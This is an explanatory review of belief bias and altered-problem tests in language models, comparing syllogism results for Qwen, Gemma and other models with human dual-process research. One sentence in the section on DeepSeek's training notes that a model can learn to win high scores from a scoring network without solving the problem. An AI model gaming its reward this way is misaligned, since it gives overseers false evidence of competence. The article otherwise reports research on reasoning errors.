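# Do reasoning models overcome content bias and altered problems?

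## What are content effects, counterfactual variants and reasoning models?

A language model learns to continue text by training on a very large body of it, and people now ask such models questions that require reasoning. Researchers who test that reasoning find two kinds of error. A model sometimes judges an argument partly by whether its conclusion is believable, and it sometimes gives the usual answer to a familiar problem that has been changed so that the answer is no longer right. People make both errors too, and many psychologists think slow, deliberate thinking protects them from at least the first. Since late 2024, AI companies have trained models to write out long reasoning before they answer. It is an open question whether this protects models in the same way, and some of the disagreement comes from loosely defined terms.

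A short argument shows the first error:

> All canines are cats.
> All canines are dogs.
> Therefore, some dogs are cats.

The argument is valid even though its conclusion and first premise are false, because validity requires only that the conclusion must be true if the premises are. If the premises were true, any canine would be both a cat and a dog, so at least one dog would be a cat. This assumes that at least one canine exists. In modern logic, both premises would be true if there were no canines, and the conclusion could then be false. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025), the source of the example, follows the older convention that every term has at least one member.

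Plausibility, by contrast, is whether a statement is true or believable in the real world. An argument like this one, where logic and belief lead to different answers, is called a conflict item.

### Measuring a content effect

Bertolazzi and colleagues built 1,280 such arguments from ten families of words (one family is labradors, dogs and canines) and the 64 possible pairs of premises in classical logic. Each argument is valid or invalid and has a plausible or implausible conclusion, which gives four combinations. The table shows an example of each, with the accuracy of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model Alibaba released in September 2024. The model has no thinking mode and was prompted to reply with only "valid" or "invalid".

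| Logic | Conclusion | Example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | Plausible | All labradors are canines; all labradors are dogs; so some dogs are canines | 100.00% |
| Valid | Implausible | All canines are cats; all canines are dogs; so some dogs are cats | 60.92% |
| Invalid | Plausible | No dogs are cats; no canines are cats; so some dogs are canines | 67.50% |
| Invalid | Implausible | All dogs are labradors; some labradors are not canines; so no dogs are canines | 98.04% |

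Accuracy is nearly perfect where logic and belief agree, but falls below 70% where they conflict. This is a content effect, a change in the accuracy of a logical judgement caused by the meaning of the sentences rather than their logical form. When people or models judge arguments, the content effect is called belief bias. They accept believable conclusions too often and unbelievable ones too rarely.

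To get one figure out of four, Bertolazzi and colleagues take the accuracy that a plausible conclusion adds among valid arguments and the accuracy that an implausible conclusion adds among invalid ones, and average the two:

$$CE = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(A_{\text{valid, plausible}} - A_{\text{valid, implausible}}) + (A_{\text{invalid, implausible}} - A_{\text{invalid, plausible}})\right]$$

For Qwen2.5-32B, the first gap is 100.00 − 60.92 = 39.08 points and the second is 98.04 − 67.50 = 30.54 points. Their mean is 34.8 points, or 0.348 on a scale from −1 to 1. A model that ignored the premises and called every plausible conclusion valid and every implausible one invalid would score 1.

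The content effect can also be read as the average rise in "valid" verdicts when the conclusion becomes plausible and the logic stays the same. For example, an accuracy of 67.50% on invalid arguments with plausible conclusions means that the model labeled 32.50% of them valid. When the conclusion was implausible, it labeled only 1.96% of invalid arguments valid.

A content effect of zero is harder to interpret. A model that answered "valid" every time would score 100% in both valid cells and 0% in both invalid ones, so its content effect would be exactly zero. Random guessing would also produce a content effect near zero. The measure is therefore informative only alongside overall accuracy, which was 81.6% for Qwen2.5-32B.

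Other researchers use the same or a similar name for different measures. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) subtracts accuracy on arguments where logic and belief conflict from accuracy on those where they agree. This gives the same number as the formula above if all four cells count equally. The organisers of a 2026 competition at SemEval, a series of shared tests in language processing, average the accuracy gap due to plausibility with the gap between valid and invalid arguments. The model that always answers "valid" would get 50 points out of 100 by that rule and zero by the formula of Bertolazzi and colleagues. Content effects from different papers are therefore comparable only after checking how each was calculated.

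### Three tests that researchers run together

Belief-conflicting content keeps the logical form of a problem but changes the nouns. The right answer depends only on the form, so any change in accuracy is due to the meaning of the words. Such a test can't show whether a model relies on memory of particular problems, because the interfering belief is about things in the world, such as dogs and cats, and need not come from a textbook exercise.

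Counterfactual variants take a familiar task and change a rule or condition so that the usual answer or procedure is wrong. For example, 35 + 27 is 62 in everyday arithmetic but 63 in base 9, where the carry comes at nine. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 and other models of the time on several such tasks, including addition in base 9. Riddles can be changed in the same way. A well-known one asks whether a kilogram of steel or a kilogram of feathers is heavier, and the answer is that they weigh the same. If the question is changed to two kilograms of feathers, that answer is wrong.

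The usual measure is the variant drop, which is accuracy on the original task minus accuracy on its variant. A large drop suggests that the model solved the original partly by recall, or by a procedure tied to the usual conditions. But the variant may simply be harder. Even someone who understands number bases will make more slips in base 9 than in base 10. A stock answer is better evidence, because the model's wrong answer is the one we would expect if it were solving the original problem.

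An answer-preserving variant changes a problem's wording or format but not its solution, for example by renaming the characters or reordering the premises. A drop in accuracy on these variants shows that a model is sensitive to the surface of a problem, but not whether it can override its habitual answer, because that answer is still correct. A model that had memorised the steel-and-feathers riddle and could recognise it in any wording would pass every answer-preserving variant and fail the version with two kilograms.

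The literature does not clearly separate content effects from counterfactual variants. In one of their counterfactual tasks, Wu and colleagues rewrote the premises of logic problems to contradict common sense, which makes the problems belief-conflicting too. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, a survey by Song, Han and Goodman (2026), classifies content effects as cognitive biases and uses "robustness" for unstable performance across minor variations, whether or not the variation changes the answer. There is some reason to study conflict items and counterfactual variants together, since both have a ready response that is wrong. Song and colleagues describe a general weakness of this kind in language models, which they call poor inhibitory control. Inhibitory control is psychologists' term for holding back a default response when the situation calls for another.

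The word "counterfactual" has a stricter meaning in the study of causation, where it refers to what would have happened if something had been different. In *Executable Counterfactuals*, Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues (2025) break this kind of inference into steps and test it with small computer programs. One program takes a number x and draws a hidden number r between 2 and 8. If x is above 15, it returns x + r when r is below 5, and r × x otherwise. If x is 15 or less, it returns r − x.

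Suppose the program received x = 20 and returned 24. What would it have returned for x = 10, with the same r? One first works backwards from the result to find that the hidden number r must be 4 (abduction). Then one changes x to 10 while keeping r the same (intervention), and runs the program again to get 4 − 10 = −6 (prediction). If the question had stated r, only the calculation would remain. Models struggle with the backward step. Accuracy fell by 25 to 40% when the researchers withheld r, even for strong 2025 models such as o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model.

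Vashishtha and colleagues object that benchmarks of altered problems, including Wu and colleagues', use the causal term "counterfactual" for something simpler. These problems state everything the solver needs, so the solver only has to apply the changed rule. The objection is fair, although Wu and colleagues did define the term plainly, as a variation on the default conditions of a task. There is also some overlap between altered problems and causal counterfactuals. *RE-IMAGINE* (2025), which describes a way to generate altered benchmark problems, treats each problem as a graph of calculations. Changing one input to the graph corresponds to a causal counterfactual, but changing an operation or adding an irrelevant fact has no causal counterpart. Tests such as the one in *The Illusion of What If* (2026) are furthest from altered problems, because they ask models to write out the long-range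 consequences of an imagined change to the world. A poor essay on such a test is evidence about a model's causal knowledge, but little evidence about whether it can add in base 9.

### Chain of thought and thinking mode

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and each new token depends on all the text so far. If the model first writes intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, its answer also depends on those steps. In chain-of-thought prompting, the user asks for these steps in the prompt, and the model itself is unchanged. For instance, Bertolazzi and colleagues asked models to think step by step instead of giving a one-word verdict, which shrank the content effect in most of them.

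During reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems whose answers are known, a program checks each final answer, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make the kind of reasoning behind the correct attempts more likely. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (12 September 2024) introduced o1, an early reasoning model. According to OpenAI, o1 learned through this training to correct its mistakes, break difficult steps into easier ones and try another approach when the first failed. Its accuracy rose with more training and with more time spent thinking. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American high-school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems on average, while GPT-4o, which does no such thinking, solved 12%. OpenAI showed users only a summary of the reasoning, so outsiders could not inspect the chain of thought.

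The Chinese company DeepSeek described its own version of the method in January 2025, in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that the rewards for reasoning came from fixed rules, which checked whether the answer matched, whether code ran correctly and whether the output had the right format. DeepSeek avoided using a second neural network to score outputs at this stage, because a model in training can learn to get high scores from such a network without solving the problem. These rules reward any reasoning that reaches the right answer, and they work best in mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check. A model trained this way may still let its beliefs about dogs and cats affect how it judges an argument, so this needs to be tested.

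A reasoning model is a language model trained, largely through reinforcement learning, to write long chains of thought before answering. Researchers measure how long it thinks by counting its reasoning tokens, the tokens it produces while thinking. Many of these models have a thinking mode, a setting that lets the user switch the long reasoning on or off.

Alibaba's Qwen3 models, for example, let users turn thinking on or off (*Qwen3 Technical Report*, 2025). Alibaba first trained the model to think at length, then fine-tuned it on a mixture of examples with and without thinking. When the user turns thinking off, the software places an empty thinking section before the answer, and the model has learned to reply directly after it. A user can also cut the thinking short and have the model answer from what it has so far. According to *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026), only the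 flagship models, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-235B-A22B, were fine-tuned on this mixture. The smaller models, up to 14 billion parameters, learned both modes from the flagships. They include Qwen3-14B, which Bertolazzi and colleagues also tested.

The switch lets researchers run one model twice on the same questions, with thinking on and then off, while its weights and knowledge stay the same. This is a much better experiment than comparing different models. If a reasoning model from 2025 shows less belief bias than an ordinary model from 2024, thinking may have little to do with the result, because the two also differ in their training text, size and much else. For example, when Bertolazzi and colleagues asked models for a one-word verdict, Qwen3-14B had a content effect of 0.213, against 0.348 for Qwen2.5-32B. The newer model was less biased even without being asked to reason step by step.

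*Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), a study of how models evaluate sources, used this design on Qwen3-32B and three models that Anthropic released in late 2025 (Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5). All four treated sources with impossible statistics much like sources with valid ones. Thinking did not help any of them tell the two apart, though it did change how strongly a source's presentation swayed them, by an amount that varied between models. The task is very different from syllogisms, but the design isolates the effect of thinking better than a comparison between different models could.

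Even so, a model can still reason in its visible answer when thinking is off. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, gave Qwen3-8B problems from the 2024 AIME. With thinking on, it solved 63% and wrote 11,394 tokens on average. With thinking off, it solved 24% and still wrote 4,062 tokens, more than twice as many as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary model of similar size. The visible answers contained words like "wait", followed by corrections. Wang and colleagues also had another language model classify the thinking-off answers of three Qwen3 models in mathematics and science, and it found reasoning in 92 to 100% of them. The paper's sample prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, so part of this is prompted chain of thought, and a prompt that allows a one-word reply leaves less room for it.

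Further training can increase this leakage, in which a model reasons even with thinking turned off. *Thinking Leakage* (2026) lists several earlier cases where models trained in thinking-off mode kept thinking anyway, including one whose answers were nearly as long as with thinking on. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) attributes a large part of the accuracy gained in such training to this leakage. Comparisons of the two modes therefore often compare more thinking with less. Where the extra reasoning helps, they will understate the benefit of thinking unless researchers force short answers in thinking-off mode.

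### Content effects in earlier models

Language models showed content effects well before any of them had a thinking mode. The standard reference is *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind study first released as a 2022 preprint, *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*. The published version tested Chinchilla, two sizes of PaLM 2, Flan-PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5, none of which is a reasoning model. In the main tests, the models wrote no reasoning. Instead, the researchers measured the probability each model assigned to each answer in a fixed set. They wrote new problems so that the models could not have seen them in training, and gave the same problems to people in the United Kingdom, 625 in a first sample and 360 in a second.

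The easiest task was a one-step inference, such as deciding whether seas are bigger or smaller than puddles if puddles are bigger than seas. People and models did well on it, and the researchers detected no significant effect of content on accuracy. On syllogisms, which were harder, content affected people and every model. The main error was accepting an argument with a believable conclusion regardless of its logic.

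The remaining task was the Wason selection task, which the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in the 1960s. Four cards each have a letter on one side and a number on the other. Their visible sides show D, F, 3 and 7. The rule is that if a card has a D on one side, it has a 3 on the other. Which cards must you turn over to find out whether the rule is true?

Most people correctly choose D, and many also choose the 3. But the 3 cannot break the rule, because the rule allows any letter behind a 3. The other card to turn over is the 7, because a D on its back would break the rule. Now suppose the cards represent people in a bar, and the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21. The cards show beer, soda, 25 and 16. Far more people correctly choose to check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old, although the logic is the same.

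Lampinen and colleagues had people and models pick exactly two cards, so a random guess is right one time in six. The people did no better than chance overall. People, Chinchilla, the larger PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5 did significantly better with realistic rules than with arbitrary ones; in the other two models the advantage fell just short of significance. The large models generally did better than the people. People tended to pick the two cards that the rule mentions. Models did this less often, but more often picked a card like the F, to which the rule does not apply. Unlike the syllogisms, this task has no conflict items, because a rule about letters and numbers contradicts nobody's beliefs. The gap between realistic and arbitrary rules therefore reflects how much familiar content helps.

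The slowest 15% of human participants, who spent more than 80 seconds on the problem, beat chance on the realistic rules but not on the arbitrary ones. Prompted chain of thought also helped some of the stronger models, especially when the prompt contained worked examples of exactly the reasoning required. Lampinen and colleagues compare this to what psychologists call System 1 thinking, which is fast and intuitive, and System 2 thinking, which is slow and deliberate. The analogy is loose because the slow participants chose to take longer and may have been more careful or better at logic to begin with, whereas the researchers could run the same model with and without the reasoning steps. Extra time was also associated with better answers on the realistic rules, while chain of thought raised accuracy on the arbitrary and nonsense ones.

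## Does deliberate thinking reduce belief bias in people?

Psychologists' standard figures for belief bias come from *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning* (Evans, Barston and Pollard, 1983), which reports three experiments with 120 students at Plymouth Polytechnic in England. Most of the students read passages of about 80 words, written like newspaper articles, with two premises embedded in each. They then judged, with no time limit, whether a given conclusion had to follow if the passage was true.

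Every argument had one premise with "no" and one with "some", such as "no cigarettes are cheap" and "some addictive things are cheap". Swapping the terms in either premise doesn't change its meaning, as it would in "all dogs are animals". Earlier researchers had suspected that people who seemed to show belief bias were actually reading premises backwards, but that misreading would not change whether these arguments are valid. The table shows how often the students accepted each kind of argument as valid.

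| Logic | Conclusion | Example | Exp. 1 (24 people) | Exp. 2 (64) | Exp. 3 (32) | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | Believable | No cigarettes are cheap; some addictive things are cheap; so some addictive things are not cigarettes | 92% | 86% | 91% | 89% |
| Valid | Unbelievable | No addictive things are cheap; some cigarettes are cheap; so some cigarettes are not addictive | 46% | 62% | 53% | 56% |
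| Invalid | Believable | No addictive things are cheap; some cigarettes are cheap; so some addictive things are not cigarettes | 92% | 66% | 67% | 71% |
| Invalid | Unbelievable | No cigarettes are cheap; some addictive things are cheap; so some cigarettes are not addictive | 8% | 13% | 6% | 10% |

The last column averages the experiments, weighted by number of participants, and matches the figures that later writers often quote. These figures are acceptance rates, but the content effect is calculated from accuracy. The correct response is to accept valid arguments and reject invalid ones. Accuracy on valid arguments is therefore 89% when the conclusion is believable and 56% when it is not, while accuracy on invalid arguments is 29% when the conclusion is believable and 90% when it is not.

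$$CE = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(89 - 56) + (90 - 29)\right] = \tfrac{1}{2}(33 + 61) = 47 \text{ points, or } 0.47$$

A believable conclusion raised the rate of "valid" verdicts by 47 percentage points on average, while validity raised it by 32. Overall accuracy was 66%.

This figure varies between samples of people. The three experiments individually give 0.65, 0.39 and 0.50. *The Effects of Logical Status and Believability on Accuracy in Evaluation Tasks* reports accuracies of 96, 66, 34 and 54% for another sample, in the order of the table, which gives a figure of 0.25. Qwen2.5-32B's 0.348 falls within this range, but the model's syllogisms covered all 64 pairs of premises and the Plymouth ones covered only a few, so these numbers aren't a sound basis for ranking the model against people.

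Belief affected acceptance of invalid arguments more (61 points) than valid ones (33). One explanation is that people accept believable conclusions without checking the logic, and check it only when a conclusion is unbelievable. Evans and colleagues found little sign of this when they had students think aloud, since 43% of the transcripts for believable conclusions never mentioned a premise, compared with 38% for unbelievable ones. They preferred two other explanations. One is that an invalid conclusion may still be compatible with the premises, so accepting it doesn't contradict them. The other is that their materials were unbalanced, since other students had rated the believable conclusions near the top of a seven-point scale but the unbelievable ones only about a point below the middle.

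Thinking aloud, which is also the nearest human counterpart to a prompted chain of thought, did not reduce the content effect. In the second experiment, the effect was 0.50 for the 16 students who thought aloud and 0.39 for the 16 who worked silently. With groups this small, the gap may be due to chance, and tests found no differences between the groups.

What people talked about mattered more. When a valid argument had an unbelievable conclusion, students who mentioned only the conclusion rejected the argument 70% of the time, compared with 30% for those who worked from the premises to the conclusion. When an invalid argument had a believable conclusion, students who mentioned only the conclusion accepted the argument 73% of the time, and those who started from the premises still accepted it 54% of the time. Only about a quarter of the transcripts started from the premises.

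### The case for two systems

*In two minds* (Evans, 2003) explains such results as a competition between two systems. The fast System 1 supplies the response based on belief. The slow System 2 works one step at a time and depends on working memory, the small store that holds information while people use it. Only System 2 can follow an instruction to ignore what people know about cigarettes. Stronger instructions to reason logically reduce belief bias but don't remove it.

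In the default-interventionist version, which Evans and Stanovich (2013) defend, fast processes produce a default answer that stands unless slow reasoning intervenes. If this view is right, anything that hampers slow reasoning should lower accuracy on conflict items but not on other items, where the default is already right.

A time limit hampers deliberate thinking. In a 2005 experiment by Evans and Curtis-Holmes, people who had to answer within ten seconds showed substantially more belief bias and gave fewer correct answers than people without a time limit. This shows that correct answers often need time. Bago and De Neys (2017) point out in *Fast logic?* that it does not show that people first think of the believable answer and then correct it, because they might have reasoned slowly from the start.

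Another way to limit deliberate thinking is to occupy working memory. In *Dual Processing in Reasoning*, De Neys (2006) gave 308 psychology students in Leuven eight syllogisms. Half were conflict items, such as "All mammals can walk; whales are mammals; so whales can walk". Before each syllogism, some students saw four dots scattered on a grid for 0.85 seconds and had to reproduce the pattern after answering. Others had an easier pattern of three dots in a row, or no pattern. Accuracy on conflict items fell as the pattern got harder. Accuracy on the other items did not change, so the dots had not simply made the syllogisms harder to read.

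De Neys also measured each student's working memory. Students with more working memory did better on conflict items, as the theory predicts. But the four-dot pattern lowered accuracy on these items in every group, by 13% among those with the most working memory, 16% in the middle group and 22% among those with the least. Even the students with the least working memory seem to have been doing some slow reasoning that the dots could disrupt. Because De Neys assigned students to the dot patterns at random, the drop in accuracy is better evidence that deliberation plays a causal role than a comparison between careful and careless people would be.

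Many studies have made such comparisons, and most found similar results. *When logic and belief collide* (Stupple, Ball and colleagues, 2011) sorted participants by how logical their answers were and found that the most belief-biased group answered fastest. *Individual differences in working memory capacity and resistance to belief bias* (Robison and Unsworth, 2016) found that 157 participants were slower and less accurate when validity and believability conflicted.

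A common measure of the willingness to deliberate is the Cognitive Reflection Test, three questions that each have a tempting wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. In one recent study, higher scores on the test went with less belief bias for only some conclusions. Aslanov, Tobar-Henríquez and Guerra (2025), in *Prior beliefs impair logical reasoning about syllogisms on sexual violence*, gave 104 people arguments whose conclusions either condemned or excused sexual violence. The more participants agreed with a conclusion, the more readily they called the argument valid. This bias was weaker in people with higher reflection scores when the conclusion excused violence, but not when it condemned it. The analysis was exploratory, and the researchers had based their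 main predictions on a standard questionnaire about sexist attitudes, which did not predict any of the results.

### People who are right at once

If people get conflict items right by slowly correcting themselves, their first answers should be wrong. Bago and De Neys tested this by asking for two answers to each problem, one immediately and then another with unlimited time. They recruited 419 people online for four experiments. In the first, they only told participants to start with whatever answer came to mind. In the second, participants had three seconds to give their first answer once the conclusion appeared, about as long as other participants had needed just to read it and click. In the third, participants had to memorise dots while giving their first answer, and the fourth combined the deadline with the dots.

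The table shows what happened on the conflict syllogisms, averaged over the four experiments.

| First answer | Final answer | Share of trials |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | 48.1% |
| Right | Right | 42.3% |
| Wrong | Right | 6.0% |
| Right | Wrong | 3.6% |

Of the correct final answers, 87.6% had been correct the first time. In a second task, on probabilities, the share was 74.8%. People did sometimes correct themselves after deliberating, but rarely. When they changed an answer, they took longer and had been less confident. Accuracy on the other syllogisms was about 77% for first answers and 78% for final ones, so with unlimited thinking time the content effect fell only from roughly 0.31 to 0.29.

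Guessing may explain some of the first answers, but it is a poor explanation of the whole result. Participants chose between two options, and 46% of their first answers to conflict syllogisms were correct, close to the 50% expected from guessing. However, Bago and De Neys argue that guessers would do equally badly on the other syllogisms, where people got about 77% right. Participants also tended to repeat the same pattern from one conflict syllogism to the next, and they were confident in the answers they kept.

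People may also have deliberated before their first answer, because the premises appeared one at a time, for two seconds each, before the three-second clock started. But they were already holding the dots in memory by then, and correct first answers became slightly more common under this load. This contrasts with De Neys's own 2006 experiment, in which a similar memory task lowered accuracy. The 2006 experiment has the stronger design, because the later comparison is between separately recruited groups and leaves out the trials on which people misremembered the dots. The two results are compatible, since deliberation may help some people on some items while many others don't need it.

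The difficulty of the logic probably matters too. Bago and De Neys used short arguments such as "All dogs have four legs; puppies are dogs; so puppies have four legs", which adults may have learned to handle without effort, while the Plymouth arguments were harder. Bago and De Neys propose that people intuitively produce both a logical response and a believable one, and usually give the stronger of the two. Later two-response studies found the same pattern of correct first answers in other tasks, including moral choices and decisions about sharing money.

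Experiments that ask people to judge believability and ignore logic also suggest that people process logic quickly. Bago and De Neys recount that when Handley and colleagues gave people these instructions in 2011, participants were slower and made more errors if a conclusion's validity conflicted with its believability. According to *When fast logic meets slow belief*, the default-interventionist view predicts no such interference, because it holds that people judge believability before they process logic.

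Bago and De Neys describe similar evidence from Newman and colleagues. People answering under a deadline were already slightly more likely to accept valid inferences than invalid ones, and the difference grew when they had time to reflect.

### Reasoning in defence of a first view

So far the disagreement is about how often deliberation is needed. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026) summarises a more basic objection from Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber. On their theory, human reason evolved to produce arguments that persuade others and to evaluate other people's arguments, rather than to help people find the truth on their own. Reasoning is then itself a kind of intuition about reasons, and it shares the biases that psychologists blame on fast thinking. The theory implies that people who reason with nobody to object will mostly find support for the view they started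 with.

The Plymouth transcripts contain something like rationalisation. Students who accepted an invalid but believable conclusion brought up irrelevant information more often than those who rejected it, and Evans and colleagues read some of their explanations as justifications of a decision already made. The two-response results also fit, since people kept a wrong answer on 48% of trials even with unlimited time, but they may not have thought again. Pure rationalisation would not easily explain why memorising dots lowers accuracy on conflict items, because disrupting reasoning that only defends the first answer should not reduce accuracy. It also would not easily explain why people changed more answers from wrong to right than from right to wrong.

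Dan Kahan and colleagues drew a stronger conclusion from experiments with political data in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2017). They showed about 1,100 American adults a small table of numbers and asked what it implied. When the table described a trial of a skin cream, people who were good with numbers did better. When the same numbers described gun control and crime, people did better if the correct answer suited their politics, and this gap was largest among the people who were best with numbers. Kahan interprets this as skilled people using their skill selectively, to override a first impression they dislike.

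That would count against the idea that better reasoning protects against bias, but the result has not held up well. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large probability sample of Americans. Their finding is evidence against the claim that skill makes the bias worse, but it does not show that skill removes the bias. Reading a table about gun control also differs in many ways from judging a syllogism about cigarettes.

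Other critics doubt that there are two kinds of process at all. *What remains of "belief bias" once we generalise logic to probabilities?* (2020) treats premises as more or less probable instead of true. In its experiment, people's inferences from "if" statements were mostly more coherent than chance, whether or not they believed the premises. When their inferences weren't coherent, they were usually underconfident about arguments with unbelievable premises. Some apparent bias may therefore be reasonable doubt about the premises. Such doubt explains the Plymouth results less well, because people there were told to assume the premises were true and still accepted 71% of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions.

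Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, model people on language models. In their theory, a person acts by completing patterns, and deliberate reasoning is the same process carried out with explicit rules in mind. They offer this as an alternative explanation of the data behind dual-process theories. If they are right, people and language models are more alike than the usual analogy suggests, but slow thinking has no special power to overrule fast thinking.

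### What the analogy predicts for models

Any prediction depends on what counts as System 2 in a model. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, likens all token-by-token generation to slow thinking, which would put a one-word verdict and ten pages of reasoning in the same category. Lampinen and colleagues' comparison is more useful here, because it likens only the written intermediate steps to System 2. With thinking mode in that role, the default-interventionist view leads to three predictions:

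1. The content effect falls when thinking is on. The improvement should come from conflict items, as the losses did when De Neys loaded people's memory.
2. It falls further with more thinking. Heavier memory loads did more damage in people, but unlimited extra time changed few answers in the two-response experiments, so this has weaker human support.
3. Conflict items take longer. A model should use more reasoning tokens on them than on arguments of the same logical form whose conclusions agree with the logic.

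Longer thinking when belief and logic conflict would reveal little by itself about how people resolve the conflict. *Belief-Logic Conflict Resolution in Syllogistic Reasoning*, a study of how long people look at each part of an argument, also predicts that these conflicts take time, although it assumes that belief and logic operate in parallel from the start.

The rival prediction is that thinking rationalises a first answer. The content effect would then stay about the same with thinking on, or even grow, because the extra tokens would defend the believable verdict. Chuma and colleagues expect something similar. They argue, from theory and not from an experiment on belief bias, that a model's written steps are a continuation of the same generation process, not a second system that checks it. But if human reasoning is one-sided because it evolved to persuade, a model whose training rewarded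 correct answers need not share the fault. It could still acquire the fault from human text, or because each token depends on the earlier ones, so an early lean towards one verdict can shape the steps that follow.

Researchers can run a version of the two-response experiment on a model with a thinking mode, using its verdict with thinking off as the first answer and its verdict with thinking on as the final one. If thinking corrects belief bias, changes from wrong to right on conflict items should clearly outnumber changes from right to wrong. People changed from wrong to right on 6.0% of trials and from right to wrong on 3.6%.

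## Do reasoning models judge arguments by logic rather than by belief?

Reasoning models now show almost no content effect on short syllogisms. On longer arguments, they are still less accurate when the conclusion contradicts world knowledge, though belief may not explain all of that drop.

Bertolazzi and colleagues made the fullest comparison, testing ten models on 384 of their 1,280 syllogisms. Each model judged the arguments twice, once with a one-word verdict and once after step-by-step reasoning. The table gives the content effect (CE) and accuracy in each condition.

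| Model | Released | CE, one word | CE, after reasoning | Accuracy, one word | Accuracy, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | September 2024 | 0.418 | 0.147 | 75.7% | 89.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | September 2024 | 0.361 | 0.072 | 77.5% | 94.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | September 2024 | 0.348 | 0.095 | 81.6% | 94.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | March 2025 | 0.213 | 0.104 | 81.0% | 89.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | March 2025 | 0.129 | −0.006 | 86.7% | 94.7% |
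| Gemma 3 27B | March 2025 | 0.182 | 0.021 | 87.3% | 97.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | April 2025 | 0.194 | 0.003 | 80.6% | 97.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | April 2025 | 0.218 | 0.014 | 86.0% | 96.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | April 2025 | 0.213 | 0.017 | 86.5% | 98.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | April 2025 | 0.063 | 0.064 | 90.9% | 95.6% |

On average, the content effect fell from 0.234 to 0.053, according to the paper's appendix. The main text gives slightly different values after reasoning for two models, 0.096 for Qwen2.5-32B and 0.014 for Qwen3-14B.

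Most of the improvement came from conflict items. When Qwen2.5-32B reasoned first, its accuracy rose from 61% to 93% on valid arguments with implausible conclusions, and from 68% to 87% on invalid arguments with plausible conclusions. Qwen3-14B's accuracy rose from 61% to 98% on the first type and from 91% to 98% on the second. The default-interventionist view of human reasoning predicts this pattern, but the result is a weak test of that view because both models already scored 97% or more on the other items and had little room to improve on them.

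For the Qwen3 models, "after reasoning" very probably means their trained thinking mode. Bertolazzi and colleagues describe them as thinking models and instructed them to think concisely to save computation. Even this brief thinking almost removed the content effect in three of the four models. But the effect was just as close to zero in Gemma 3 12B and 27B, which are not thinking models, when they were prompted to reason. On arguments this short, prompted chain of thought can be enough to almost remove the content effect.

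Qwen3-32B is the exception. Reasoning raised its accuracy by almost five points but left its content effect unchanged, because the gains were on invalid arguments. Of the 87 valid arguments with implausible conclusions, it wrongly rejected 9 without reasoning and 11 with it. After reasoning, it rejected only one of the 75 valid arguments with plausible conclusions, so the remaining errors do look like belief bias. When Bertolazzi and colleagues averaged over three wordings of the prompt, the effect fell a little, from 0.079 to 0.063.

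### Two studies with less favourable results

Written reasoning can also lead a model to the believable answer. Maraia, Valentino and colleagues (2026), in *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models*, give an example:

> All cows are mammals.
> Some mammals are not birds.
> Therefore, no birds are cows.

The argument is invalid, because both premises could be true in a world where every cow was a bird. The model classified it as valid on the grounds that no bird can be a cow "because a bird is not a mammal". This fact is true, but the premises do not include it. The conclusion does follow once the model adds it.

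Maraia and colleagues report that this pattern appeared consistently across conflict items, but they don't say how often. They tested six ordinary and hybrid models and scored each by multiplying its accuracy by one minus its belief bias, so a perfectly accurate, unbiased model gets 100. Chain of thought helped in this study too, raising the average score on English syllogisms from 58.1 to 72.0, but it left much more bias than Bertolazzi and colleagues found.

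Three models appear in both studies, which draw on the same earlier collection of syllogisms. The table converts Bertolazzi and colleagues' figures to the same score.

| Model | Bertolazzi and colleagues, no reasoning | Bertolazzi and colleagues, after reasoning | Maraia and colleagues, no reasoning | Maraia and colleagues, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44.0 | 76.5 | 50.8 | 81.7 |
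| Gemma 3 12B | 75.5 | 94.1 | 79.4 | 86.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 68.1 | 96.8 | 72.3 | 83.1 |

Without reasoning, all three models did slightly better in Maraia and colleagues' study than in the other study. With reasoning, Qwen2.5-7B was still better, but Qwen3-14B was 14 points worse. The most likely reason is that Maraia and colleagues asked for a conclusion "within a few sentences" and cut every answer off at 512 tokens, which would most harm a model trained to think at length. If Qwen3-14B was in thinking mode, some of its reasoning was probably cut off before it reached a verdict. When an answer had no clear verdict, the scoring program looked for the word "valid" or "invalid" in the last 200 characters. This explanation is tentative because the two studies also used different sets of logical forms.

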